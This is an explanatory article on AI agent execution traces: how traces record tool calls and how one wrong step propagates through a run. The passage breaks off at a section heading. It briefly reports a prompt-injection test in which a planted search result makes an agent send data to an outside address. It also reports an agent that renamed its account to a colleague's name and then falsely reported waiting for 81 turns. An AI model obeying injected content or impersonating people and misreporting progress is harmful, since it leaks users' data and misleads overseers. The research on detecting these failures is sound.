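# Execution traces of AI agents and how one changed step affects the rest of a run

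## What an execution trace records

An execution trace records, in order, which tools an AI agent called in one run, the arguments it passed and what each tool returned. Many papers call this record a trajectory. An agent here is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools, read their results and choose what to do next. Developers read traces to find out why a run failed, to rerun recorded behaviour, and to check what an agent did to someone's files or money. An agent's later steps build on its earlier ones, so one different choice of tool, or one different value passed to a tool, can change everything after it.

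### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, explains how a model uses tools. The model outputs a structured request, the developer's code (or Anthropic's servers) carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. Engineers call the program around the model the harness.

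1. The harness sends the model the history so far: the standing instructions, the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, and whatever earlier rounds added.
2. The model replies with ordinary text, which ends the turn, or with a tool call.
3. If the reply is a tool call, the harness parses it and runs the tool.
4. The harness appends the tool's output to the history and goes back to the start.

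Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a tool call as an object with an identifier, the name of the tool, and an input object that holds the arguments and has to fit a schema. An argument, or field, is one named value in the input object, such as a customer number or a date. The harness uses the identifier to match each result to the call that produced it.

The history grows with each pass through the loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post about the company's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can take in and produce in one call. The agent therefore also has to manage that window.

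### The formal definition

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, write a run as a sequence of steps

Π = s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, where sᵢ = ⟨toolᵢ, argsᵢ, resultᵢ⟩.

A step is one tool call and its output. The agent's context at step i, written Γᵢ, concatenates all earlier inputs, outputs and reasoning text. The model chooses toolᵢ and argsᵢ based on Γᵢ. The tool then returns resultᵢ, which becomes part of the context for step i+1.

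*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the same material into smaller units. It defines a trajectory as a list of events, each either a call (a tool name with arguments) or a return (a tool name with a result). The distinction makes little difference for most purposes, but it helps when a tool crashes halfway, because the list can include a call that has no return.

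### An invented example

In an invented example, a customer support agent receives this request: "Dana Reyes in Bristol says the ceramic lamp in her latest order arrived broken. Refund the lamp and confirm by email." The agent makes five calls.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_customers | name: "Dana Reyes" | Two matches: C-1041, Leeds, dana.r@example.com; C-2877, Bristol, d.reyes@example.org |
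| 2 | list_orders | customer_id: C-2877 | Two orders: O-5530, 2 March; O-5619, 19 March |
| 3 | list_items | order_id: O-5619 | Two items: I-1, ceramic lamp, £48.00; I-2, linen shade, £15.00 |
| 4 | issue_refund | order_id: O-5619; item_id: I-1; amount: 48.00; reason: "damaged" | refund_id: R-907; status: accepted |
| 5 | send_email | to: d.reyes@example.org; body: "We have refunded £48.00 for your ceramic lamp. Reference R-907." | status: queued |

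Two customers share the name, so the agent has to pick one. The trace has no separate entry for that decision and shows only its result, the value C-2877 in step 2. To judge whether the agent chose well, a reader has to compare the word "Bristol" in the request with the output of step 1. The choice between the two orders has no entry of its own either.

### The order of steps and the graph of dependencies

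The table gives the order in which things happened. It does not directly give the dependencies, that is, which step used which earlier output. For the refund run a reader can work them out by following the values:

- Step 2 takes the customer number from step 1.
- Step 3 takes the order number from step 2.
- Step 4 takes the order number from step 2, and the item number and price from step 3.
- Step 5 takes the email address from step 1, the item's name and price from step 3, and the refund number from step 4.

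These dependencies form a graph with seven arrows between steps. Five steps allow at most ten arrows, one from each step to every later step, so the run is neither a simple chain nor fully connected. The arrow from step 1 to step 5 is the easiest to overlook because three steps lie between them.

That arrow matters when something goes wrong. Suppose that in step 2 the agent passes C-1041, the customer number of the Dana Reyes in Leeds, and that she has also bought a ceramic lamp. Steps 3 and 4 then concern her order, and the refund goes through without an error message. But the email address comes straight from step 1. If the agent copies the Leeds address, a stranger receives both the money and the email. If it copies the Bristol address, the woman with the broken lamp is told she has a refund that actually went to someone else. Correcting the customer number in step 2 and rerunning steps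 3 and 4 doesn't check the email address.

Suppose instead that the agent gets the customer right but writes "late delivery" as the reason in step 4. The shop's statistics on damaged goods will be slightly off, but the rest of the run can go on exactly as before because step 5 does not use the reason. The sequence shows only that three steps follow the wrong customer number and one follows the wrong reason. The graph shows that the refund depends on the customer number and that no later step uses the reason.

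Drawing the graph is harder than the example suggests because a trace contains values but not their provenance, the record of where each value came from and which later steps used it. The £48.00 in the email appears in both the output of step 3 and the agent's arguments to step 4, and the table doesn't show which one the model copied. Some dependencies don't involve a copied value. The agent used the word "Bristol" in the output of step 1 to choose the customer number for step 2, but "Bristol" is not an argument of any call.

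Cai and colleagues call the two cases explicit and implicit propagation. Propagation is explicit if fragments of the earlier data appear in the later data, possibly reworded. It is implicit if the earlier data controlled the agent's decision without its content appearing. One of their test cases uses an agent built on AutoGen, a Microsoft framework, that normally searches the web and passes what it finds to a tool that executes code. An attacker plants a search result with a bogus compliance rule requiring the agent to send all results to an outside address first. The agent obeys and calls a different tool. Comparing text will not reliably expose the link here, because the planted page changed which tool the agent called. To detect the link, they replace the suspect search result with neutral content and ask whether the agent would still make the call.

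A step in one trace can also depend on a step in another. In another test case from the same paper, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast to its long-term memory on day 1, then retrieves it in a new session on day 4 and writes the figure into a report. The second session's trace records the retrieval and the report, but not which document the forecast came from.

NeuroTaint, an auditing program built by Cai and colleagues, reconstructs such links from finished logs. On 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of the links it flagged were real, and it found 93.5% of the links that existed. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an earlier system. These scores are good evidence that a program can recover many dependencies from a log. They are weaker evidence of how well it would do on the messier logs of ordinary work, because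 the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is meant to catch.

### The calls and the world they change

Steps 1 to 3 of the refund run only read from the shop's database. Step 4 changes the payment ledger, and step 5 puts a message in a mail queue. The trace records what the tools reported about these changes, which may differ from what eventually happens. The bank could reject the payment an hour after the tool reported "accepted", and an email reported as "queued" might never arrive.

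Fu and colleagues make this distinction in their notation by adding a second sequence to the trajectory of calls and returns. This sequence is Σ = (σ₀, σ₁, …, σₘ), where σ₀ is the state of the environment at the start and σⱼ is its state after the j-th completed call. They use "execution trace" only for the two sequences together, while the more usual sense, given at the start, requires only the calls and outputs. If nobody else changes the shop's systems during the refund run, σ₀ to σ₃ are identical, σ₄ contains a new refund and σ₅ a new message.

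Recording the intermediate states of a run can reveal violations that don't appear in the log or the final state. Fu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is editing documents and runs a script with the harmless name audit.py. Besides its advertised job, the script creates a directory it has no authority to create, and a later cleanup step deletes the directory. The log records that the script ran but not what it did, because the agent never opened the source code. The final state of the machine is also clean, so an evaluator who has only the log and the final state would pass the run as secure.

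A trace can also suggest harm that never happened. For example, malicious code that tries to download something with the program curl achieves nothing on a machine without curl. So Fu and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish between the model attempting a risky action, the action being executed, and harm resulting. A list of calls is good evidence of the attempt but much weaker evidence of the harm. Recording the whole environment after every step would provide the missing evidence, but they think this would take too many resources on real systems with large file systems and databases. Their evaluation framework, RAS-Eval, observes only the parts of the environment mentioned in its rules.

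### How tracing systems store a run

Software engineers had tools for recording what programs do long before there were agents, and agent developers have largely adopted them. The basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation, nested under the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for such data, has drafted conventions for generative AI. In the layout that OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes, a top-level span named invoke_agent covers the agent's turn, and beneath it sit a chat span for each call to the model and an execute_tool span for each tool that ran. The software-monitoring company Sentry prescribes the same nesting in Sentry's *Manual instrumentation*. The refund run, stored this way, would come to twelve spans:

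```
invoke_agent support-agent
├── chat
├── execute_tool search_customers
├── chat
├── execute_tool list_orders
├── chat
├── execute_tool list_items
├── chat
├── execute_tool issue_refund
├── chat
├── execute_tool send_email
└── chat
```

The last chat span belongs to the model's closing message. Indentation shows which span started another, but not which span used another's output. For example, issue_refund and list_items are siblings in this tree, even though the refund took its amount from the item list. A reader needs the arguments and outputs to recover these dependencies, but many tracing services leave them out unless the developer switches them on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the tool's name as a recommended field of the execute_tool span, and its arguments and result as opt-in.

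The meaning of "trace" varies a little in these systems. At Cloudflare, which hosts web applications and agents, a trace is the tree of spans for one turn, meaning one request to the agent and its response. A session may contain many turns, so if Dana Reyes wrote back the next morning, the agent's reply would be recorded in a second trace. Cloudflare also adds spans when an agent asks for approval, and places any subagent's work under the operation that invoked it.

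These field names are not final. OpenTelemetry has moved the generative AI conventions to their own repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Wang's article for the vendor TrueFoundry, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), dates the move to June 2026. It reports that, as of 21 August, the repository still labelled the conventions "Development" and had no official release. It also lists newer operations, including one for planning. The fields mentioned here come from the edition before the move, so developers should check them against the version their tool emits.

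### What a bare list of calls leaves out

The five rows of the refund table show what the agent did, but they don't explain why or let a reader predict what it would do with the same request tomorrow. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for much of the missing information.

The table omits the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. A line such as "refund anything under £50 without asking a manager" would account for step 4. The table also omits the tool definitions, which give the name, description and argument schema of every tool the agent could have called, including the ones it did not. For example, the shop may also have had a tool for sending a replacement lamp. Both fields are opt-in in OpenTelemetry, which advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be long.

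A trace can also record the model and its settings. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model the developer requested and the model that answered, which may differ. In its sample values, the request names "gpt-4" and the response names the dated version "gpt-4-0613". Sampling settings, such as temperature and top_p, control how random the model's choice of words is, and therefore its choice of tools and arguments. A developer can also send a seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed as only "more likely" to return the same result.

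A bare list also does not show what the model's input contained at each step. In a long run, the harness may have dropped or condensed early outputs to stay within the context window, so a value that appears in the trace may have been missing from the input when the model chose its next step. An optional field for input messages can hold the history the model received, though the conventions allow recording tools to filter or shorten it.

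The hidden state of the tools is the hardest omission to repair. The output of step 2 depends on what the shop's order database held at that moment, and the output of step 4 depends on the payment provider's rules and balances. One OpenTelemetry field can identify the data source an agent used, but it cannot record the source's contents. Because the hidden state can change, repeating a recorded call later may return a different result. A tool may also do things that don't appear in its output, as with audit.py.

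## Why one changed step can alter the rest: mechanisms and models

In the version of the refund run where the agent picks the wrong Dana Reyes, it passes C-1041, the Leeds customer's number, in step 2. If that customer bought the same lamp in a sale, the five calls go as follows.

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_customers | name: "Dana Reyes" | The same two matches, Leeds and Bristol |
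| 2 | list_orders | customer_id: C-1041 | One order: O-5588, 14 March |
| 3 | list_items | order_id: O-5588 | One item: I-1, ceramic lamp, £44.00 |
| 4 | issue_refund | order_id: O-5588; item_id: I-1; amount: 44.00; reason: "damaged" | refund_id: R-907; status: accepted |
| 5 | send_email | to: dana.r@example.com; body: "We have refunded £44.00 for your ceramic lamp. Reference R-907." | status: queued |

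Every call succeeds, and the tools, their order and the status messages match the correct run. But six of the eight arguments after step 1 have different values, and a seventh, "I-1", has the same text but now refers to an item in a stranger's order. Step 2 is the divergence point, the first step at which the two traces differ. Propagation is the effect of that deviation on the correctness of later steps. It happens in three ways here: the agent copies wrong values, the changed history influences its later choices, and its tools change things outside the run.

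### Copied values

The wrong customer number brings up order O-5588, and the agent passes that order's number and price on to the refund. These later calls would be correct if the customer number were, so a reviewer who checks each step only against the one before it will find nothing wrong after step 2.

A copied value can also change which tool the agent should call. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built test tasks in which each tool takes a number and returns another, which the model must pass to the next tool. In their routing tasks, the correct next tool depends on whether the number is odd or even. One wrong number can therefore lead a model to call a different tool even if it follows the rule perfectly.

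### A changed history

The email address in step 5 comes from step 1, which returned both customers' addresses, so the agent had to choose between them again. By then its history held three calls about the Leeds customer, which made her address the natural choice. The agent's choice in step 2 therefore influenced its choice in step 5, even though it copied nothing from step 2 into the address field.

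The effect would be larger if the Leeds customer had never bought a lamp. Step 3 might then have listed only a rug. The agent could go back to the search results, refund the rug, or write to say that the shop has no record of a lamp. Each choice would lead to a different sequence of tool calls.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether errors in a model's history make further errors more likely. At each turn, the model looked up the number assigned to a word and added it to a running sum. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous sum correctly, even if that sum was already wrong. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, including in models with more than 200 billion parameters.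 The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of an error-filled record may be another error.

The Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Agents that run on reasoning models may therefore be less susceptible to it, though it is less clear how much this protects them in ordinary work. In the running-sum task, the model could recompute the total without its earlier answers, and its written reasoning did not refer to them. A support agent can't ignore its history, because it needs the history to identify the customer.

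### A changed world

Suppose the agent notices the mistake after step 5. It can call list_orders again with C-2877, refund the right lamp and write to the right customer. But the shop has already paid £44.00 to someone in Leeds, who also has an email confirming it. Repeating the later steps with the correct value does not reverse that payment. The agent needs a separate action to do that, such as cancelling the refund, and the payment provider may not offer one.

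Retries can repeat an action when a reply gets lost. If the provider accepts the refund but its response never arrives, the agent may send the request again. Conventional software guards against this with an idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an agent's model writes each request anew. It might word the reason for the refund differently the second time, for example as "broken", and a key calculated from the new request would then not match the original key.

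Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how often agents duplicate actions. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated a write that was still in progress, or that had been delivered again, in 56–74% of episodes. Attaching a key to every write lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. In UndoBench, retrying after a lost acknowledgement duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Both benchmarks create these conditions on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often duplicates occur in normal use.

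Wang and colleagues also describe a run in which an agent's actions changed both its history and the world. The agent, working in a simulated software company, had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It waited because its history suggested that it had asked the right person. The account kept its new name after the run ended.

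### What stops propagation

An error message often stops a wrong value before it affects later steps. If the agent had mistyped the customer number as "C-10411", the shop's database would probably have rejected it. Noorain and colleagues distinguish syntactic errors, where the call does not parse or does not fit the tool's schema, from semantic errors, where the tool runs and returns something wrong. The program that runs the tools catches syntactic errors, but semantic errors, such as choosing the wrong Dana, produce no error message.

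Agents also notice explicit errors more often. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. An agent may notice an error and still fail to recover, that is, to remove the error or the obstacle it caused. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on a large set of interdependent tools, some models gave up on a task after a temporary tool error when they could have tried another way.

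A cross-check can catch a silent error. The refund tool could require a postcode, or the agent could compare the city listed in step 1 with the request before paying. Wang and colleagues report that 72% of 95 failed runs contained evidence of the error before the failure, and that agents rarely acted on it. A language model annotated those runs, so the exact share is uncertain.

Some differences between runs never become errors. Two agents may write the same date as "19 March" and "2026-03-19", or word a confirmation email differently. Noorain and colleagues convert numbers written as text into ordinary integers before scoring, so that a difference in format does not count as a wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* avoids much of the problem by comparing end states. It runs the same model with and without a disturbance, and measures recovery by how much of the undisturbed run's end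 state the disturbed run reproduces. Two undisturbed runs can also end differently, so it scores those against each other too.

### Success as a power of p

The simplest model of a long run leaves all of this out. It assumes that a task has N steps and that the agent gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before:

P(all N steps right) = pᴺ

At p = 0.99, a five-step run such as the refund succeeds about 95% of the time. Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for task length and find that the longest task an agent can complete with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of one half, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99, 139 at p = 0.995 and 693 at p = 0.999. People often cite the formula to explain why long runs fail, but it also implies that a small gain in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks possible.

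It rests on several assumptions:

- Every step is equally hard. In practice, choosing between two customers with the same name is harder than copying a refund number. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that models could maintain a simple counter where they failed at the running sum of Sinha and colleagues, which needs a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn.
- Errors are independent of each other.
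- Any error ruins the task, so the agent can't correct itself and no error is harmless. A wrong refund reason that no later step uses already breaks this assumption.

The share of runs without errors depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose agents get 99% of steps right on average, in runs of 100 steps. If errors are independent, about 37% of runs have no errors. If instead all the errors occur in 2% of the runs, and half the steps in those runs are wrong, the average is still 99%, but 98% of runs have no errors.

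For such reasons, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks, treats independent compounding as a null model, a baseline for comparing real runs, rather than an established law. One example is Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business in runs that can exceed 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model also had runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. The collapses were not clearly linked to the context window filling up. These results look more like two kinds of run than a steady accumulation of independent errors. The survey also cites work on coding agents that found signs of trouble in a trace before the run failed, which would not happen if each step's chance of error were unrelated to earlier steps.

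But a poor fit to pᴺ does not by itself show that errors cause further errors, because differences in task difficulty can also produce one. Suppose an agent never errs on half of a set of tasks and gets each step right with probability 0.98 on the other half. After 100 steps, about 57% of runs are still free of errors, whereas pᴺ gives 37% for the average accuracy of 0.99. This gap appears even though earlier steps have no effect on later ones. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to hold the task and model fixed, or change the history themselves, as Sinha and colleagues did.

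### A failure chance that depends on history

Wang and colleagues replace the constant p with a chance of failure that can vary from step to step. Let λₜ be the probability that a run fails at step t, given that it has not failed before. The probability of getting through N steps without failure is then

S(N) = (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ), with n = N.

This follows from the rules of probability without assuming independence. The earlier model is the special case in which every λₜ equals 1 − p. In general, λₜ is an average over all the histories that have survived so far, while the chance of failure for a particular run depends on what its history contains. If the agent picks the wrong Dana in 5% of runs, and a payment to the wrong person counts as the failure, the average chance of failure at step 4 is about 5%. For an individual run, however, the chance is close to zero if the history contains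 C-2877 and close to one if it contains C-1041.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) found this kind of dependence in real tool use by comparing repeated runs by the same model on the same task. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. After a call to a tool outside this list, the probability that the next call was also outside it rose by 22.7 percentage points. Because the model and task were held fixed, the mixture of easy and hard tasks described above cannot explain the rise. It could also occur because some unusual tools are used together, for example when an agent opens a file with one program and needs that program's other tools to edit it. Lee's measure also compares only tool names, so it would give the wrong-Dana run a perfect score.

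Wang and colleagues report that when SWE-agent, an early coding agent, used GPT-4, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Hard edits are more likely to fail both times, which may account for part of the gap.

A failed attempt can also make a retry more likely to fail if its record stays in the context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent that must make T successful calls in a row. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. If the attempt fails, its record stays in the context and raises the failure rate of each call to ε₁, so the chance of success falls from (1 − ε₀)ᵀ to (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. With ten calls and invented rates of 2% and 10%, the first attempt succeeds 82% of the time and a retry 35%. At least one of the two attempts succeeds 88% of the time, compared with 97% if the retry had the same failure rate as the first attempt.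 In this model, the agent does better to retry with the failed attempt removed from its context, though this would not undo actions the attempt had already taken, such as paying a refund.

The probability that a run contains no errors does not depend on how the agent performs after an error. It is the probability that step 1 is right, times the probability that step 2 is right after a correct step 1, and so on, so the product includes only correct histories. Performance after an error does affect how many mistakes follow and whether the run can still succeed, so a mathematical model of these outcomes has to track runs after their first error.

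### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

Wang and colleagues do this with three states. A clean run contains no active error. A contaminated run contains one that the agent could still remove. A failed run contains irreversible damage. The table gives the probability of moving in one step from the state on the left to each of the other states.

| | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
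| From clean | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| From contaminated | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| From failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here q is the chance that an error enters, r the chance of recovery, and b the chance that contamination turns into irreversible failure. In the wrong-Dana run, contamination enters at step 2 and remains through step 3, which only reads from the database. The run fails at step 4 if the shop cannot get its money back.

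Take first a task without irreversible failure, such as one in which the agent only searches and reads, so that b = 0. If cₜ is the share of runs that are clean after t steps, then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − q)cₜ + r(1 − cₜ).

The first term covers clean runs that stay clean, and the second covers contaminated runs that recover. With q = 0.05 and no recovery, the clean share after 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With r = 0.5, the share falls from 95% after one step to 92.8% after two and 91.7% after three, then settles near 91%, which is r/(q + r). It settles there because as many runs recover in each step as become contaminated.

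| Chance of recovery per step | Clean after 20 steps | Clean in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 0% |
| 5% | 56% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% | 67% |
| 25% | 83% | 83% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

The table shows how many runs are clean at a given moment, including those that have recovered from an error. In every row, 36% of runs have been clean throughout after 20 steps. A 50% chance of recovery doesn't prevent errors, but it removes most of them within a step or two.

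If b is above zero, every run that goes on long enough will fail irreversibly, because some contaminated runs are lost in each step. Recovery delays this considerably. With illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the share of runs that have not failed after 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. In a real run, b changes from step to step. It is close to zero while the refund agent reads from the database and rises sharply when the agent issues the payment, so a check between steps 3 and 4 is more useful than the same check after step 5.

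*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a related model to recorded runs. It sorts the agent's intermediate behaviour into states such as reasoning, calling a tool and reading an output, estimates how often a run moves between them, and adds two final states, success and failure. The result is an absorbing Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one and a run never leaves a final state. The three-state model also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. This is a strong assumption for language models, whose next call can depend on anything in their context. For example, two contaminated runs may have very different prospects if one contains a visible contradiction and the other doesn't.

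The recovery rate is also hard to measure. Noorain and colleagues extended the three-state idea by separating contamination caused by syntactic errors from contamination caused by semantic errors, each with its own recovery rate. They could not estimate these rates by comparing each call with a fixed correct run, because their tools calculate outputs with constants that the model never sees. Once a model has gone wrong, it can produce the expected value only by luck. None of 580 contaminated steps led back to the correct run, but a model that corrects itself 20% of the time would also have scored zero. As a partial remedy, they also score whether each call correctly continues from the value the model actually has. This shows how much a contaminated history harms the next step, but the calls can no longer all be checked against a single right answer.

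### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

Researchers in robotics studied compounding errors before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a program learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Ross and Bagnell noted in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the usual theory of machine learning does not apply, because the policy's own actions determine the situations it meets later. One mistake can take the policy somewhere the expert never went, where it has no examples to follow and may go on making mistakes.

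*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound for a policy that imitates an expert over T steps (the horizon), with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. If the policy chooses a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations the expert visits, its expected total penalty is at most the expert's total penalty plus T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil.

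The bound is tight, meaning that cost does grow this fast in some problems. Ross and colleagues give the formula for a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item from the one before. With an error rate of 1% on correct inputs, the program would make an average of one mistake in 100 predictions. If it uses its own predictions as inputs, the formula gives about 29 mistakes. Because the total cost cannot exceed the number of steps, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the extra cost as at most the smaller of T and T²ε, up to a constant factor. At an error rate of 1%, these two values are equal at 100 steps. For longer runs the bound is just the number of steps, so it gives no useful information.

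Ross and colleagues also show when growth can be slower. Suppose that ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the expert could get back on track within a few steps, u stays small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Their training method, DAgger, aims to keep ε low. It runs the policy, asks the expert what to do in the situations that come up, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives guarantees for a version of DAgger that uses logarithmic loss, the kind of loss developers use to train language models to predict text. But no training method can remove the need for u to stay small. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further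 assumptions, no algorithm avoids quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can ask the expert questions.

Part of this carries over to agents that use tools. An agent's calls determine what it reads next, just as a policy's actions determine the situations it meets. The error rate in the expert's situations corresponds to accuracy in a clean-history run, where the model is given correct earlier steps at every point, whatever it chose itself. Noorain and colleagues found that accuracy can be much lower in a free run, where the model continues from its own earlier steps. The quantity u also has a clear meaning in the refund example. An expert who takes over after the wrong call in step 2 needs one extra call to list the right customer's orders, while an expert who takes over after step 4 may be unable to recover the £44.00.

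Other assumptions fit less well. Developers don't train language models only on the actions of a single expert, and many tasks have several correct solutions. A mistake also doesn't always lead to an unfamiliar situation. The Leeds customer's order is as ordinary as the Bristol customer's and the agent handles it competently, so nothing alerts the agent to the error. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, also exposes the model to its own mistakes during training. Sinha and colleagues suggest this as one reason the Qwen3 reasoning models did not self-condition, though another possible reason is that those models did not see their earlier reasoning.

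The losses are also distributed differently. The quadratic bound adds up a small loss for every bad step, so it describes the expected number of bad steps better than the probability that a task fails, which can't exceed one. In the refund run, the wrong customer number does almost no harm in steps 2 and 3, and nearly all the damage comes from the payment and the email. A longer run with more searches before the payment would contain more steps about the wrong customer, but the shop would lose the same £44.00.

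## Repeated runs: how often the same task produces different traces

An agent given the same request twice may produce two different traces, even with the same model, instructions and tools. Researchers measure this by running each task several times and comparing the results. Repeated runs can show how often traces differ and where they first diverge, but they are not enough to show that a difference caused a failure.

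### Why identical input gives different traces

The most familiar cause is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the refund agent's model gives the Bristol customer's number a 95% chance and the Leeds customer's number 5%, about one run in twenty refunds the wrong Dana Reyes. Lowering the temperature makes the server pick the most likely token more often, and at temperature 0 it should do so every time.

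The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, other users' requests can therefore change which one the model picks.

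The company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. The answers diverged at the next token, where 992 began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After engineers made the order of additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate test on a smaller model, this fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

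Tools can also return something different the second time, sometimes because of the first run. If the first run refunds the lamp, the order already has a refund when the second run starts. To measure the model's own variation, researchers have to reset the tools between runs or use tools that always give the same answer.

### Comparing two traces

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models with ten simulated tools, including a contact list, a calendar and a calculator, that always returned the same output for the same input. Each model attempted 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, which gave 1,140 traces. Some tasks were precise, such as booking a half-hour meeting with Bob at a stated time, and others were deliberately vague, such as "What should I focus on this week?"

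Yagubyan compared every pair of runs of the same task by the same model, using two measures. The first looks only at the names of the tools. If s and s′ are the two lists of names, then

tool-order similarity = 1 − d(s, s′) / (length of the longer list),

where d is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. The second measure looks at the arguments. At each step that both runs reach, it divides the number of name–value pairs that the two calls share by the number of distinct pairs in either call. The argument score is the average over those steps and over all pairs of runs.

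One of the tasks was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. Two invented runs of it might look like this:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | get_contact: name "Alice" | get_contact: name "alice" |
| 2 | send_email: to alice@example.com; subject "Meeting update"; body "Meeting moved to 3pm tomorrow." | send_email: to alice@example.com; subject "New time"; body "Meeting moved to 3pm tomorrow." |
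| 3 | (none) | create_note: title "Meeting"; body "Told Alice about the new time." |

Deleting the note from run B gives the same list of tools as run A, so the edit distance is 1. The longer list has three entries, so tool-order similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. In step 1 the arguments share nothing, because "Alice" and "alice" are different strings. In step 2 the calls share two of four distinct pairs (the address and the body), which scores 0.5. The argument score is the average, (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25, although both runs looked up the same person and sent her the same news.

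If run B had written its note first, tool-order similarity would still be 0.67, but the argument score would fall to 0. The argument score matches calls by position, so it would compare the contact lookup with the note, and the email with the contact lookup. So a drop in the argument score can come partly from a change in tool order.

### What varied in 1,140 traces

Average similarity was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. The models usually followed the same procedure and filled in its details differently.

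| Model | Tool order | Arguments | Distinct tool sequences in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 0.65 | 3.3 |

Vague requests lowered both scores, to 0.79 for tool order and 0.52 for arguments, compared with 0.89 and 0.72 on the other tasks. The differences between models in the argument score were not statistically significant, so for these tasks, clarifying the request may improve consistency more than switching models.

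Sixty percent of first differences between traces fell within the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests monitoring a live agent by comparing its first two calls with a reference trace. But the runs averaged only about two calls for easy tasks and three for the hardest group, so most differences had to come early. The 60% figure therefore gives little reason to expect the same in a 50-step run.

### Is variation in arguments harmless?

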